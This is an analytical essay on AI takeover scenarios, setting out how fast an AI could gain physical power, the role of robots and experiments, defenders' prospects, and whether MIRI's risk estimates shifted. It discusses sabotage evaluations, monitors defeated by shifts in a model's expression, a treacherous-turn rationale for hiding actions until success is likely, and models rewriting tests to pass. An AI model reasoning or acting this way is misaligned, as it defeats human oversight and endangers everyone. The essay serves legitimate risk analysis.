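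Tests for hidden sabotage have so far found little. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would secretly sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*. They found no confirmed case. Two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, often refused to help with safety research, but they refused openly, which is easy to notice. All of this work predates the more capable Mythos 5.

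Anthropic's assessment of the risk from its models relies partly on their limited ability to act in secret. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", but lists as a limitation that these capabilities may be stronger than the company believes. This kind of argument grows weaker as models improve. Anthropic considers it "likely" that catastrophic harm from known misalignment can be prevented, but only "somewhat likely" for unknown misalignment that affects everything a model does.

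Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight.

The reviewers also had less access to information than Anthropic has since described in an announcement about independent evaluators, and they expect different terms for future reviews. Anthropic had the right to veto this review, although METR says the company removed nothing and the conclusions did not change. The review is therefore a check on Anthropic's reasoning more than on the evidence behind it.

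## How an AI would gain physical power, and how long that takes

Even an AI that nobody suspects runs on chips in buildings that people own, power and repair. It has taken over once those people can no longer switch it off, which it may achieve by deceiving or controlling them. To survive without them, it needs machines that can do all their work. In the older stories the AI takes control and gets these machines at almost the same time, while in the 2025 stories it takes control when it still depends on human workers and then spends years replacing them.

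| Story | What the AI needs from people | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2008 and 2022 | Laboratory orders and an unwitting helper | About a week to build molecular machinery (2008), no figure for this step in 2022 |
| Sable, 2025 | Customers, workers and factories, until robots replace them | Five months to a year to win control, then at least two more years with humans alive |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Government trust and permission to build a robot economy | About two and a half years from superintelligence to the killing |

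### Molecular machines

Yudkowsky's best-known account of the fast route is in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons why he expected advanced AI to kill everyone. He claimed that a sufficiently intelligent AI with almost any connection to the outside world could easily gain overwhelming power "independent of human infrastructure". His example was the molecular route he had described in 2008. In the 2022 version, the finished machines copy themselves using sunlight and air and spread around the world unnoticed, until everyone dies "within the same second".

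That second is the length of the final attack. Yudkowsky didn't say how long the AI would need to design the machines, get them to work and spread them, all of which would happen during the hidden period. He also called the example a lower bound, meaning that a superintelligence could do at least this well and might find something better. Doubts about molecular machines therefore don't fully answer him, but nobody can estimate how long an unknown method would take.

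According to a post from AI Impacts, if everyone in a society like today's suddenly died, the AI would probably shut down, because people run the power plants that supply its electricity. Machines that can build almost anything could presumably build generators and chips. But the AI would have to finish this work, or at least secure enough power to continue it, before it killed anyone.

### Why the newer route is slow

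Harms points out in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that Sable takes over without such machines, relying instead on human helpers, a disease and robots from ordinary factories.

Sable needs people to keep the power stations and chip factories running, which limits how violent it can be. A disease that killed nearly everyone would end the conflict sooner, but it would also shut them down, so Sable's pandemic leaves most of the workforce alive.

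In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Cotra proposes that forecasters use the end of this dependence as a milestone. An AI population is self-sufficient if it could survive and keep growing without any humans. It would have to run the mines, power plants and chip factories, and repair the robots that work in them. She guesses that today's AIs need tens of millions of people.

Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not become self-sufficient within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, thinks the chance of this happening within twenty years is less than 10%. His median is fifty years, and he gives a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens. The two debated the question in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, an interview for Asterisk.

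Lee's main reason is that physical products spread slowly even after they work. Six years earlier, he had visited a company whose delivery robots carried lunch around a university campus and seemed ready to appear everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since then, but the robots are still not everywhere. A humanoid robot is much harder to build because it needs sensitive hands and has to run for years without costly repairs. Lee also expects there to be many odd jobs that robots can't do. A robot might do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, but a person would have to be there for the last 1%.

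Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their software than by their hardware, so AI progress could make existing hardware much more useful. She says manufacturers already produce thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year. The table shows how many years they would need to reach various totals, assuming they make 10,000 in the first year and every robot keeps working.

| Total robots | Production doubles every year | Production quadruples every year |
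|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 10 years | 6 years |
| 100 million | 14 years | 8 years |
| 1 billion | 17 years | 10 years |

The middle column fits Lee's estimate of 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable robots. Durability matters less than one might expect, unless the robots are extremely fragile. If production doubles every year and each robot lasts one year, factories need one extra year to reach a given number of working robots. If each robot lasts a week, they need six or seven extra years.

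*AI 2027* allows much less time. To build ten million robots in two and a half years from the same starting rate, factories would have to increase production about 25-fold each year, doubling it every eleven weeks. The story depends on superintelligence organising this build-up and governments welcoming it. Specialised machines could reduce the number of humanoid robots needed, but they also take time to build.

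Knowledge may be another bottleneck. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left only the machines and the textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. His reason is that thousands of specialists know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra replies that companies will want to train AI on this knowledge because chip production is so profitable. A very capable AI might work out the rest by reading, experimenting and learning from its mistakes.

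An AI could take over before all this happened. Lee can imagine an AI running a society in which people wear cameras and earpieces and do what it tells them, perhaps a decade or more before robots could replace them. He hopes people would refuse. Cotra worries about the point at which an AI needs only thousands or hundreds of humans, because it could then rely on a few people who were willing or coerced. Dependence on human labour is therefore a stronger reason to expect that extinction would take a long time than that takeover would.

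Cotra also thinks superintelligent AIs might skip large robots by directing laboratory research to invent small machines that copy themselves. She and Lee disagree about how fast an AI could invent such machines.

### Whether experiments set the pace

In a comment under *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier argued that intelligence might not be what limits this kind of invention. Biological engineering has a large role in Sable's story and MIRI's earlier ones, and she thought it could fail because the AI lacked data or accurate enough simulations. The biologists she had asked were "all extremely skeptical" that it could work without many rounds of experiments, which would take a long time to set up, though she allowed that they might be wrong. Harms replied that he and Collier had very different views on whether a misaligned superintelligence could take over, but he did not address her point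 about biology.

Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, has since built a mathematical model of the problem. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, describes an investigator who chooses ideas from a pool and tests them one at a time. A fraction r of the ideas would work. Intelligence, written β, is the probability that the investigator picks out the best idea instead of choosing at random. The chance that the next test succeeds is

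β + (1 − β) × r

The intelligence multiplier is this chance for the more intelligent investigator divided by the same chance for the less intelligent one. Luuk sets β at 0.9 for a superintelligence and 0.1 for an ordinary investigator. If 5% of the ideas would work, the two investigators' chances of success are 90.5% and 14.5%, so the multiplier is 6.2. As good ideas become rarer, the multiplier rises toward its upper limit of 0.9 / 0.1 = 9.

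Suppose a project needs ten discoveries, each building on the last, and every test takes a month.

| Share of ideas that would work | Ordinary investigator | Superintelligence | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18 months | 10.5 months | 1.7 |
| 5% | 69 months | 11 months | 6.2 |
| 0.1% | 99 months | 11 months | 8.9 |

The superintelligence has a big advantage on harder problems because the ordinary investigator wastes more tests on them. The superintelligence takes about as long on these as on easier problems, and never less than ten months. Luuk calls this a dilemma for believers in a fast takeoff. Intelligence helps most when it is very unclear which ideas will work, but finding out in the physical world takes experiments, and a cleverer investigator still has to wait for the results.

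Luuk also ran simulations in which some discoveries had to come before others. In one case with physical tests, each test took 100 units of time. The ordinary investigator needed 8,753 units on average and the superintelligence needed 979, so the superintelligence was 8.9 times as fast. If a unit is a day, each test takes more than three months, and the superintelligence finishes in 2.7 years instead of 24. If a unit is an hour, each test takes about four days, and the superintelligence finishes in 41 days instead of a year.

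Even in Luuk's model, an AI could develop a new physical technology in weeks if the tests were short and it needed only about ten of them. The ninefold limit on the speedup depends on the chosen values of β, which nobody has measured for human scientists. Compared with an investigator who chose almost entirely at random, the same superintelligence was 82 times as fast. A fast takeover requires only a short total time, even if the speedup is small. Luuk accepts that the total time can be short for software, because an AI can test an idea for breaking into a computer almost at once.

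An AI could also run many experiments in parallel. In the 5% case, even the ordinary investigator, running twenty independent tests at a time, would have about a 96% chance of at least one success each month and would finish the ten discoveries in under eleven months. Luuk replies that parallel tests cannot shorten a series in which each experiment depends on the previous result, and that an AI would need a lot of laboratory space to run tests in parallel. But an AI that could guess the likely results might start later experiments early and discard those based on wrong guesses.

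Better simulation could make some experiments unnecessary. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky recalled that critics used to doubt that even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold without enormous computers, and that he heard this objection less often after AlphaFold 2. AlphaFold did replace some slow laboratory work with computation, but it learned from a vast collection of protein structures that laboratories had measured over decades. Nobody has built a molecular factory, so no such collection exists for them.

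The AI might also learn more from each experiment. Yudkowsky notes that the answer to a yes-or-no question, which is one bit of information, can at best rule out half of the remaining possibilities. Twenty answers could pick out one possibility from a million, and a single experiment can record far more than twenty bits. In Luuk's model, each test settles only one idea. Luuk says richer results would make little difference because the superintelligence already wastes so few tests. But if one experiment could settle three of the necessary ideas, the minimum time would fall to about a third.

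Reasoning can suggest what to test, but Luuk doubts it can replace testing. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson, a fundamental particle, in 1964 and did not detect it until 2012. Engineers can often use a theory before it is confirmed in this way, but an untested machine may still fail for reasons its designer did not foresee.

Luuk concedes that better instruments could make later tests much faster, an effect the simulations leave out. Ten 100-day tests run one after another take 1,000 days. If each result let the AI run the next test in 20% less time, the series would take about 446 days. The AI would still have to develop the instruments and check that they worked.

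The size of these effects depends on the technology. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* calls for estimates of how long an advanced AI would need to develop particular technologies and what resources it would use, and says almost nobody is working on them. Yudkowsky's figure of a week and the biologists' doubts are both judgements made without such an estimate. The doubts are more convincing for a machine unlike anything people have built than for a robot factory, where much of the engineering already exists.

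### Whether defenders would keep up

Slow construction also gives other people time to prepare. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, says he thinks *AI 2027* neglects this. In the scenario's ending, an AI called Consensus-1 spends about three months covering open land with factories and solar panels before it attacks with biological weapons. Buterin objects that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. Yet the scenario also includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI can turn fields into factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest should be able to put sensors and air filters in buildings.

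Buterin estimates that cleaner air, immediate warning of infection and stronger immune defences could together reduce the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of 10 to 20. In his example, reductions by factors of 4, 3 and 1.5 multiply to 18. An outbreak in which each infected person would have infected 15 others would then die out, because each would infect fewer than one on average. He also expects defenders to gain in computer security, since they could use AI to find flaws in their software before releasing it.

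He doesn't claim that people would win such a war easily. A high chance that the attack would partly fail might deter an AI that was already powerful and had a lot to lose. An AI that still needed human workers would have even more reason to hesitate, because a long war could destroy its power supply.

The argument holds only if Consensus-1 does not control all the local authorities responsible for physical security, cannot disable all their defences at once by hacking, and has not persuaded people that they need no defences. Sable's story violates the spirit of the first condition, because the world depends on Sable for medical defence against the disease Sable created.

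Kokotajlo made a similar objection in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), a discussion on LessWrong. In the scenario's bad ending, nobody has learned how to make an AI loyal, and the misaligned AIs have kept any rivals from catching up, so the defenders would have to ask these AIs for equipment. Another participant, Abram Demski, added that the AIs could simply fail to develop whatever would stop them, or supply a poor version.

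Davidson thought this sabotage might expose the AIs. A company could ask its AI for the fifty most promising defences and ask human experts for a separate list. If the experts listed an excellent idea that the AI had left out, the company would have reason to suspect the AI. Kokotajlo doubted that the company would act on this suspicion, because people disagree about priorities all the time and the AI could spend generously on defences that did not threaten its plans.

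They also disagreed about how much of a lead an attacker would need. Kokotajlo feared that well-behaved AIs six months behind a misaligned superintelligence would lose. Davidson considered a six-month gap tolerable because new physical infrastructure takes years to build. Both could be right about different parts of the contest. If AI software becomes twice as capable every month, a rival six months behind has 1/64 of the leader's capability. If the number of robots doubles every year, the same rival has about 71% as many robots as the leader. A six-month lead would therefore be decisive if the outcome depends on better planning, but much less so if it depends on the number of machines.

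Yudkowsky questioned whether anyone would build the defences in time. He asked why nobody had made an AI to talk people out of delusions that chatbots had encouraged, and noted that even Covid-19 had not led to massive investment in preventing the next pandemic. Buterin had already admitted that some of his measures might be unrealistic on a short schedule. Kokotajlo suspected that a real conflict would be messier than the one in *AI 2027*, and agreed that defenders would have a better chance if superintelligence took longer to arrive.

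## Which speed claims were softened and which the argument still needs

Defenders would have a better chance if superintelligence took longer to arrive, so it matters whether Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI now expect it to. Sable's three years are weak evidence that they do, because the authors chose a slow pace partly to make the story easier to follow and believe. Their writing outside the story is a better guide. It shows that they have changed their minds on a few points, but mostly they still consider a fast takeoff likely and say that their conclusion would hold without one.

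### What became of each claim

The table uses four labels. "Dropped" means that Yudkowsky has admitted the claim was wrong. "Softened" means that he now makes the claim less firmly or less exactly, alone or with Soares. "Kept as likely" means that he and Soares still believe the claim, but their conclusion does not depend on it. "Kept as necessary" marks the claim that their conclusion does depend on.

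| Date | Claim | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | AI will spend almost no time between the level of a "village idiot" and Einstein's | Dropped | Yudkowsky says he was wrong |
| 1 December 2008 | AI will gain the ability to produce decades' worth of technology quickly within "weeks or hours" | Softened | The authors call an extremely fast rise "decently likely" and give no figure |
| 1 December 2008 | One AI will pull far ahead of all the others | Softened | They now find this "a hard call" |
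| 2 December 2008 | A self-improving AI will either stall or improve very rapidly | Softened | They now count slow improvement among the possible paths |
| 2 December 2008 | Intelligence has thresholds beyond which ability jumps | Kept as likely | They think AI will "probably" cross some |
| 2008 | Molecular machinery will take about a week | Kept as likely | Sable needs about a week too, but only after the takeover |
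| September 2021 | The economy will grow normally until everyone dies "in 3 seconds" | Softened | They now predict "endpoints, not pathways" |
| 2025 | AI will be able to take over before people know how to align it | Kept as necessary | Otherwise people could align it in time |
| November 2026 | The methods behind the Riemann proof will also improve AI research | Kept as likely | The conclusion does not need this forecast |

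AI has taken years to climb from the level of a "village idiot" towards Einstein's, as Collier points out and Yudkowsky has admitted, but that pace is weak evidence of how fast it would improve beyond the human range. In 2008, Yudkowsky attributed most of the speed to recursive self-improvement. According to AISafety.info, a website that introduces newcomers to AI risk, he now thinks that ordinary improvement by human researchers might produce big enough leaps before self-improvement begins.

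Yudkowsky has also strengthened some of his claims. In 2021 he said that AI progress since 2015 had departed from Hanson's picture even further than he had expected, and he counted this as his own mistake. He has also become more confident that thresholds exist. In *Hard Takeoff* he wrote only that the gap between chimpanzees and humans "lightly suggests" one, but on the book's website, he and Soares answer the question *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* with "Probably."

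They still rely on the comparison with chimpanzees, whose brains are a third or a quarter the size of ours, but they do not know where the thresholds for AI lie. A model three or four times larger might cross one, or researchers might need a new design and a decade of work. Their own figures show that size alone is a poor guide. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and an unofficial estimate for GPT-4 is 1.8 trillion. This 1,200-fold growth took four years and equals at least five successive increases as large as the one from chimpanzee to human brains, none of which produced an AI that could take over.

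The authors think that the outcome is the same at any speed, and that the possibility of a fast takeoff mainly affects when governments should act. If people wait until AI is slightly better than humans at everything, they may have very little time left.

Yudkowsky has widened the range of takeoff speeds that he says his conclusion would survive. In December 2008, during the original debate with Hanson, he said that his core argument would survive a takeoff of two years. He had therefore stopped relying on a takeoff of weeks long before anyone could point to the training times of large neural networks. In 2021 he allowed for AI that first doubled the world economy over four years. In their answer to *What if AI is developed only slowly*, he and Soares consider a field that stalls for six years until somebody has a critical insight, which then takes another six years to mature. They still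 call a catastrophe "very likely", though not certain.

If the predictions concern only the endpoint, hardly anything that happens before it can count against them. Christiano complained about this in 2021, when he and Yudkowsky were looking for something to bet on. They considered betting on whether the world economy would grow by 10% in a single year before the catastrophe. Yudkowsky could not win that bet until the world ended, whereas Christiano would win as soon as growth reached 10%.

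### An hour or a month

Yudkowsky's September 2021 exchange with Christiano shows why he thought the exact speed mattered so little. Christiano had argued that AI that was mediocre at improving itself would come before AI that was great at it. Yudkowsky accepted this, but thought the gap might be a month or even an hour, and that it "makes little difference" which.

He returned to his comparison with a nuclear reaction. After 10,000 rounds, a reaction in which each neutron leads to an average of 0.999 new ones shrinks to about one part in 22,000, while one with an average of 1.001 grows about 22,000-fold. A smooth change in the cause can have a sudden effect. The comparison does not show how long AI would take to cross such a threshold or how long each round would last.

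Christiano expected AI to overtake human researchers when it was about as fast as they were and its capability took about a year to double. He questioned why this would happen only once a doubling took ten seconds. He argued that if a prototype could foom in a day, a system built years earlier should have been able to foom in a month, and would have done so first.

Yudkowsky's and Christiano's accounts of takeoff differ more at the beginning than at the end. Christiano gave the example of doubling times of twelve, six and three months. If the times kept halving, the tenth doubling would take about 17 hours. He also thought a hard takeoff very likely if people refused to use AI for AI research and then changed their minds once it was powerful. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

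Yudkowsky expected the decisive AI to be an odd prototype that most of the industry had overlooked. He pointed out that none of the Wright brothers' earlier machines flew almost as well as their first aeroplane. Christiano answered that a small team can leap ahead in a neglected field, but that this gets harder as investment grows and probably can't happen once companies have spent trillions of dollars looking for every advantage.

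The evidence from 2026 favours Christiano on the approach to superintelligence. He predicted that AI would at some point make humans and AI together twice as good at AI research. METR's October estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled comes close, although it covers one company and he meant the whole field. Christiano suggested that the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. Counting from October 2026, research would then reach eight times its old pace by July 2027. The unexpectedly early Riemann proof looks more like the jumps Yudkowsky had in mind. Neither result shows how fast the last stretch to superintelligence would be.

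Yudkowsky did not think he had to win this dispute about speed. He imagined an AI that doubled the world economy over four years, before anybody built AGI, by persuading voters to open their borders and allow more housing. He wrote that everyone would still die. He needed a different argument for that conclusion, one that held at any speed.

### The one-try argument

That argument says that alignment must work the first time it really counts. Its steps are roughly these:

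1. Companies will keep improving AI until one AI, or a group of them, is able to take over.
2. If that AI is misaligned, it will take over.
3. Nobody can undo a successful takeover and start again.
4. Alignment must therefore work on the first AI that is able to take over.
5. People will not have learned enough from weaker AIs to make it work.
6. Humanity will therefore lose control for good.

The book compares the problem to launching a space probe, whose faults may appear only when no engineer can reach it. Ground tests help but do not reproduce every condition of flight.

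Speed matters little to the first four steps. AI could become able to take over in one year or in thirty. If an attempt fails and people recover, that AI was not able to take over in the circumstances, and the first real test is still to come. In a comment under *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier objected that no particular level of intelligence is enough to take over the world, because success also depends on how humans and other AIs respond. AIs might outperform human experts for a long time without being able to defeat everyone. The speed of a takeover therefore affects when an AI becomes able to win, since a fast attack leaves less time for a response.

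The speed of AI progress matters most to the claim that people will not have learned enough about alignment in time. That claim needs learning to align an AI able to take over to take longer than building one, however fast the building is. People would fail if such an AI were twenty years away and learning to align it took thirty, but they would succeed if it were three years away and alignment took two.

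Even some people sympathetic to the book are unsure that AI's capabilities advance faster than the science of aligning it. One participant in the discussion under Harms's essay called this a "medium call." A slower takeoff would leave more time for that science, but the extra time would help only if researchers used it well and the weaker AIs resembled the dangerous one closely enough for researchers to learn from them.

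### Collier and Harms on having "one shot"

Collier argued in September 2025 that the book needs a sharp break at this point. If AI improves continuously, even quite fast, she wrote, people get more than one shot at aligning it. They can study each system, see what goes wrong and do better with the next. She thought the claim that they get only one shot makes sense only if existing AIs are so different from the future superintelligence that people can learn nothing about it by studying them. Since the book hardly argues for a fast takeoff, she thought its main conclusion lacked support. After seeing an earlier version of her review, Yudkowsky told her that his arguments did not depend on a fast takeoff.

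In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Harms answered with the example of an asteroid heading for Earth. People already have spacecraft and a good deal of knowledge that would help them deflect it, but if they discover it late they have only one chance, because a failure would kill everyone. Practice on weaker AIs would also be valuable, but the problem would be easier. He thought the argument needed neither foom nor self-improvement, and he added that several AIs might rise together.

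Harms used "one shot" to mean that nobody could recover from a failure, while Collier used it to mean that nobody could learn beforehand. Christiano had drawn the same distinction in a remark that the philosopher William MacAskill quoted in his response to the book. Christiano agreed that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but he thought experiments and failures before then could teach people something. Harms is right that a failure can be final at any speed, but this does not establish that the attempt will fail, which is what the book's title asserts.

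In the comments, Collier conceded only the word "foom", which she called "the most extreme formulation" of her point. Without a radical break between the first AGI and earlier systems, she found the case for extinction perhaps plausible, but wrote, "I just can't see the argument that it's certain." She would have agreed with a book that called the chance of everyone dying unacceptably high.

Harms then agreed that the book does not show its conclusion to be certain. He thought it might be easy to predict that a misaligned, godlike superintelligence would defeat humanity, but hard to predict how good alignment science would be when somebody first built one. His concession matters more to the argument than Collier's, because it leaves open whether alignment research will succeed, while she gave up a label for one kind of fast takeoff. He still considered the danger great enough to justify slowing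 down.

Matthew Barnett, another participant, rejected the idea of a single critical AI. He compared the future to a world in which genetic engineering makes each generation of people a little more capable. These people would gradually take over companies and governments, but nobody would build "the superhuman" that suddenly seized power. AI might gain control in the same way, with people correcting its faults after each release. He thought only a foom would force developers to get one system right before releasing it.

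Others replied that people can lose control of AI before anyone notices. AI becomes harder to stop as companies and investors come to depend on it, and there may be no single event to warn people that their last chance has passed. The paper also counts the existence of any group of AIs that could seize the planet's resources as a point of no return. If Barnett is right, everything is unlikely to depend on one release. But the corrections he describes work only while people have the power to make them, so even a gradual loss of control has a last moment when people could reverse it.

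### A new mind or a cleverer one

Collier and the other commenters used Sable's first night as a test case for their disagreement. She quoted the book's description of it: "A new sort of mind begins to think." One participant answered that Sable had gained no new kind of ability. It was looking for ways to solve problems, as it always had, but had become good enough to find a way around its restrictions. The participant added that real models had already rewritten software tests to pass them.

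Collier replied that if Sable is only a stronger version of earlier models, the failures of those models should have taught its makers something about how to contain it. If those lessons are useless, Collier argued, Sable must differ from earlier models in some important way, and the story has a sharp break after all.

The participants also disagreed about whether Sable invents a new form of reasoning. Collier had written that it invents one people cannot read, but another reader corrected her, since Galvanic's engineers had built Sable to reason in vectors. A third pointed out that Sable later develops new concepts within that form of reasoning. The reader who had corrected Collier granted that Sable's ability to steer its own training is also new and "in some sense discontinuous".

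The third participant thought Sable could escape without the large overnight jump in ability that came with them. A small change in how a model expresses itself might be enough to defeat a monitor. For instance, a monitor that can't recognise sarcasm may misread a model that has started to use it. Galvanic might also have relaxed its safeguards for a test, and Sable might have behaved well until Galvanic left them relaxed.

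These alternatives support Harms's claim that a takeover does not require a foom, but they do not fully answer Collier. Engineers could test a monitor against sarcasm or unfamiliar concepts before relying on it, and they could practise on weaker models. According to the book, "deep" capabilities will eventually defeat "shallow" tricks. Collier objected that these adjectives assume the conclusion. One would have to know which safeguards are shallow and whether people could find deeper ones in time.

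In the book, Sable's general problem-solving ability grows by degree during the night, while its ability to escape appears all at once. Such a jump is one reason past lessons could fail. If progress were smooth, the argument would need another reason to expect them to fail.

Soares has proposed such a reason, which he calls a "sharp left turn". AISafety.info describes it as an AI quickly learning to apply its abilities in many new fields, while its alignment fails to carry over to them. People did something similar when they began to do physics, for which evolution had never prepared them. A sharp left turn does not require recursive self-improvement, but it is still fairly sudden. Alexander, who reviewed the book favourably, wrote that he did not really understand why its authors expected an AI to become dangerous too fast for anyone to notice.

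### The world before superintelligence

Collier credited Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, with the related point that AI will keep improving until somebody builds a superintelligence, so the world will probably be very different by then. People may have better tools, more experience with dangerous AIs and many capable AIs to help them. Anyone who argues that alignment will fail has to consider what people could do with these advantages.

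Shlegeris also complained that his opponents kept switching between arguing that AI would progress suddenly and arguing that it would be just as dangerous if it progressed gradually. He wanted to examine the gradual case separately. If a dangerous behaviour first appears in an AI that can take over, the question is whether researchers could have found signs of it in weaker models by looking harder.

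In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the law and security publication Lawfare, Kraus (2025) found Sable's world implausibly unchanged. Galvanic does no real safety testing on an AI that can solve the Riemann hypothesis, and hundreds of companies adopt it just as uncritically. Governments have no meaningful AI regulation. Intelligence agencies blame Sable's cyberattacks on human hackers, and nobody suspects an AI of causing the pandemic. Kraus thought job losses, scams or attacks involving AI would probably have alarmed the public long before this point.

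By late 2026 the real world already differed from the story in some of these respects. A government institute was testing advanced models, and the public had learned, belatedly, that AI agents had attacked real targets.

Yudkowsky had also cited Covid-19 in 2021 as a reason to expect a poor response. Rich countries had not rushed to build more vaccine factories after securing most of their own doses. A slow takeoff would give more warnings, but he expected people to waste many of them.

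In remarks quoted under *Contra Collier on IABIED*, MacAskill put more hope in help from AI. He argued that people could align a system somewhat weaker than AGI, use it to help align an AGI, and then use both to align the next system, so they would not have to align a strong superintelligence by themselves. He accepted that progress from automated research to superintelligence might take only months, but thought AI could do a great deal of research in that time.

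Each step in this chain would have to work. If there were ten steps and each had a 95% chance of success, all ten would succeed about 60% of the time. But people could recover from failures in the early steps, when the AI was too weak to take over. If only the last three steps were critical, the chance that all three succeed would be about 86%. Gradual progress therefore helps most if people learn its lessons early, while they can still recover from mistakes. These figures assume that the steps fail independently, whereas a hidden fault in one AI might spread to every successor it helped to align.

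According to Kraus, the authors reply that an AI clever enough to solve alignment would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people could not tell its good solutions from its bad ones. Anthropic's experiment with Claude agents partly supports each side, since the agents far outperformed the human researchers, but on a safety problem that people had chosen and knew how to score.

Kraus mainly asked why Yudkowsky and Soares expect a "clean break" between AIs weak enough to study safely and the first AI that could defeat humanity. Some such line must exist if an AI ever becomes able to take over, but he doubted that methods that worked just below it would suddenly stop working just above it.

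Yudkowsky had suggested one answer in 2021. It resembles Bostrom's treacherous turn and depends on the AI's incentives rather than a leap in its intelligence. An AI that could hide only 95% of what it was doing would do nothing suspicious, because its developers would catch it, but one that could hide everything might act, even if it came only two hours later. If an AI attempts a takeover only when it sees at least a 90% chance of success, an improvement from 89% to 91% is enough to move it from waiting to trying. Harms made the related point that weaker AIs might not even think about taking over, since such thoughts would be of no use to them.

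This is a better reason to expect a break than foom is, because it would apply even if AI improved very slowly. But it assumes that AIs judge their chances well and wait patiently, and the agents that broke out of OpenAI and attacked real targets in 2026 did neither. Researchers can learn from the failures of such careless AIs before any AI can take over. However, the agents in the British tests were trying to complete tasks people had set them, so their mistakes are weaker evidence about an AI with its own plans and a reason to wait.

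## Whether the estimate of risk changed

Yudkowsky makes weaker claims about speed than he did in 2008, but he has not become more hopeful. He and Soares still think that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone will die. Whether they should have lowered their estimate of the risk depends on how much safer a slow takeoff would be than a fast one.

### The record since 2000

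Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to build a superintelligence, but according to Collier, his aim soon changed as he came to worry about the risks. In his 2008 posts on hard takeoff, he said how long he expected it to take but not how likely he thought a catastrophe was, so there is no percentage from those posts to compare with his later estimates.

By 2022 Yudkowsky had more or less given up hope. On 1 April he announced, ostensibly as a joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". According to Kraus, Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was obviously not going to solve the alignment problem "or even try very hard".

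In early August, *AI poses 95% risk of human extinction, expert says* (2025) quoted Soares as telling The Times that the chance of extinction was "at least 95%" if current trends continued. A New York Times profile of Yudkowsky, which Currier (2025) dates to 12 September, also appeared in DT Next as *DoomsdAI*. It opens with the reporter's first meeting with Yudkowsky, some time earlier, when Yudkowsky said there was a 99.5% chance that AI would kill him.

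The two figures estimate different things. Soares's applies only if the world stays on its present course, which excludes a halt to AI development, while Yudkowsky's remark, as the profile reports it, has no such condition. The gap between them is also wider than it looks, because a 99.5% risk leaves a one in 200 chance of survival, while a 95% risk leaves one in 20.

Harms, who does alignment research at MIRI, wrote in a footnote to *Contra Collier on IABIED* that he and some colleagues there were "more optimistic than Eliezer", but he gave no numbers. Arnold (2025), in *The title is reasonable*, defended the book's title as probably true but was less confident of it than Yudkowsky and Soares. Soares shows no sign of becoming less pessimistic. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, a 2026 interview from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, presents him as still warning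 of extinction after most people had moved on.

AI researchers in general give much lower figures. A book review quoted by Currier cites a 2024 survey of 2,778 of them, in which the median respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5%. Among those who had thought a lot about the question, the median was 9%.

### When a slower takeoff should lower the estimate

Suppose that somebody will certainly build a superintelligence, and that every takeoff counts as either fast or slow. Then

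Total risk = P(fast) × risk if fast + P(slow) × risk if slow

Two hypothetical forecasters both put the risk at 99% if takeoff is fast, and both lower their probability of a fast takeoff from 90% to 30%. They disagree only about the risk if takeoff is slow.

| Risk if takeoff is slow | Total risk when P(fast) is 90% | Total risk when P(fast) is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 98.6% | 96.2% |
| 30% | 92.1% | 50.7% |

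The second forecaster's total falls from 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.921 to 0.3 × 0.99 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.507. The first forecaster changes her mind about speed just as much, but her total falls by only 2.4 percentage points, as her chance of survival rises from 1.4% to 3.8%. An estimate may therefore stay the same because the forecaster believes slow takeoffs are almost as deadly as fast ones, rather than because she is stubborn. The two forecasters should be arguing about how deadly slow takeoffs are.

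Under the same formula, a person's estimates of the total risk and the chance of a fast takeoff imply a minimum risk for slow takeoffs. The next table gives that minimum, assuming that a fast takeoff always kills everyone.

| Total risk | Minimum risk if slow, when P(fast) is 90% | Minimum risk if slow, when P(fast) is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 99.5% (Yudkowsky's figure) | 95% | 99.3% |
| 95% (Soares's figure) | 50% | 92.9% |

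Somebody who was nearly sure of a fast takeoff could put the total risk at 95% and still give a slow one only a 50% chance of being deadly, but somebody who thinks a slow takeoff is more likely could not. Softening the claims about speed therefore makes such a high estimate depend more on the arguments that slow takeoffs are deadly. Yudkowsky and Soares call an extremely fast rise "decently likely" without giving a number, so we can't say how much more.

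"Slow" can also mean very different lengths of time. In *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz argued that what people now call slow progress is still so fast that humanity effectively gets one chance, although with plenty of warnings beforehand. A forecaster whose expected timescale grows from two weeks to two years may have good reason to keep nearly the same estimate of risk, but would have much less reason to do so if it grew to thirty years.

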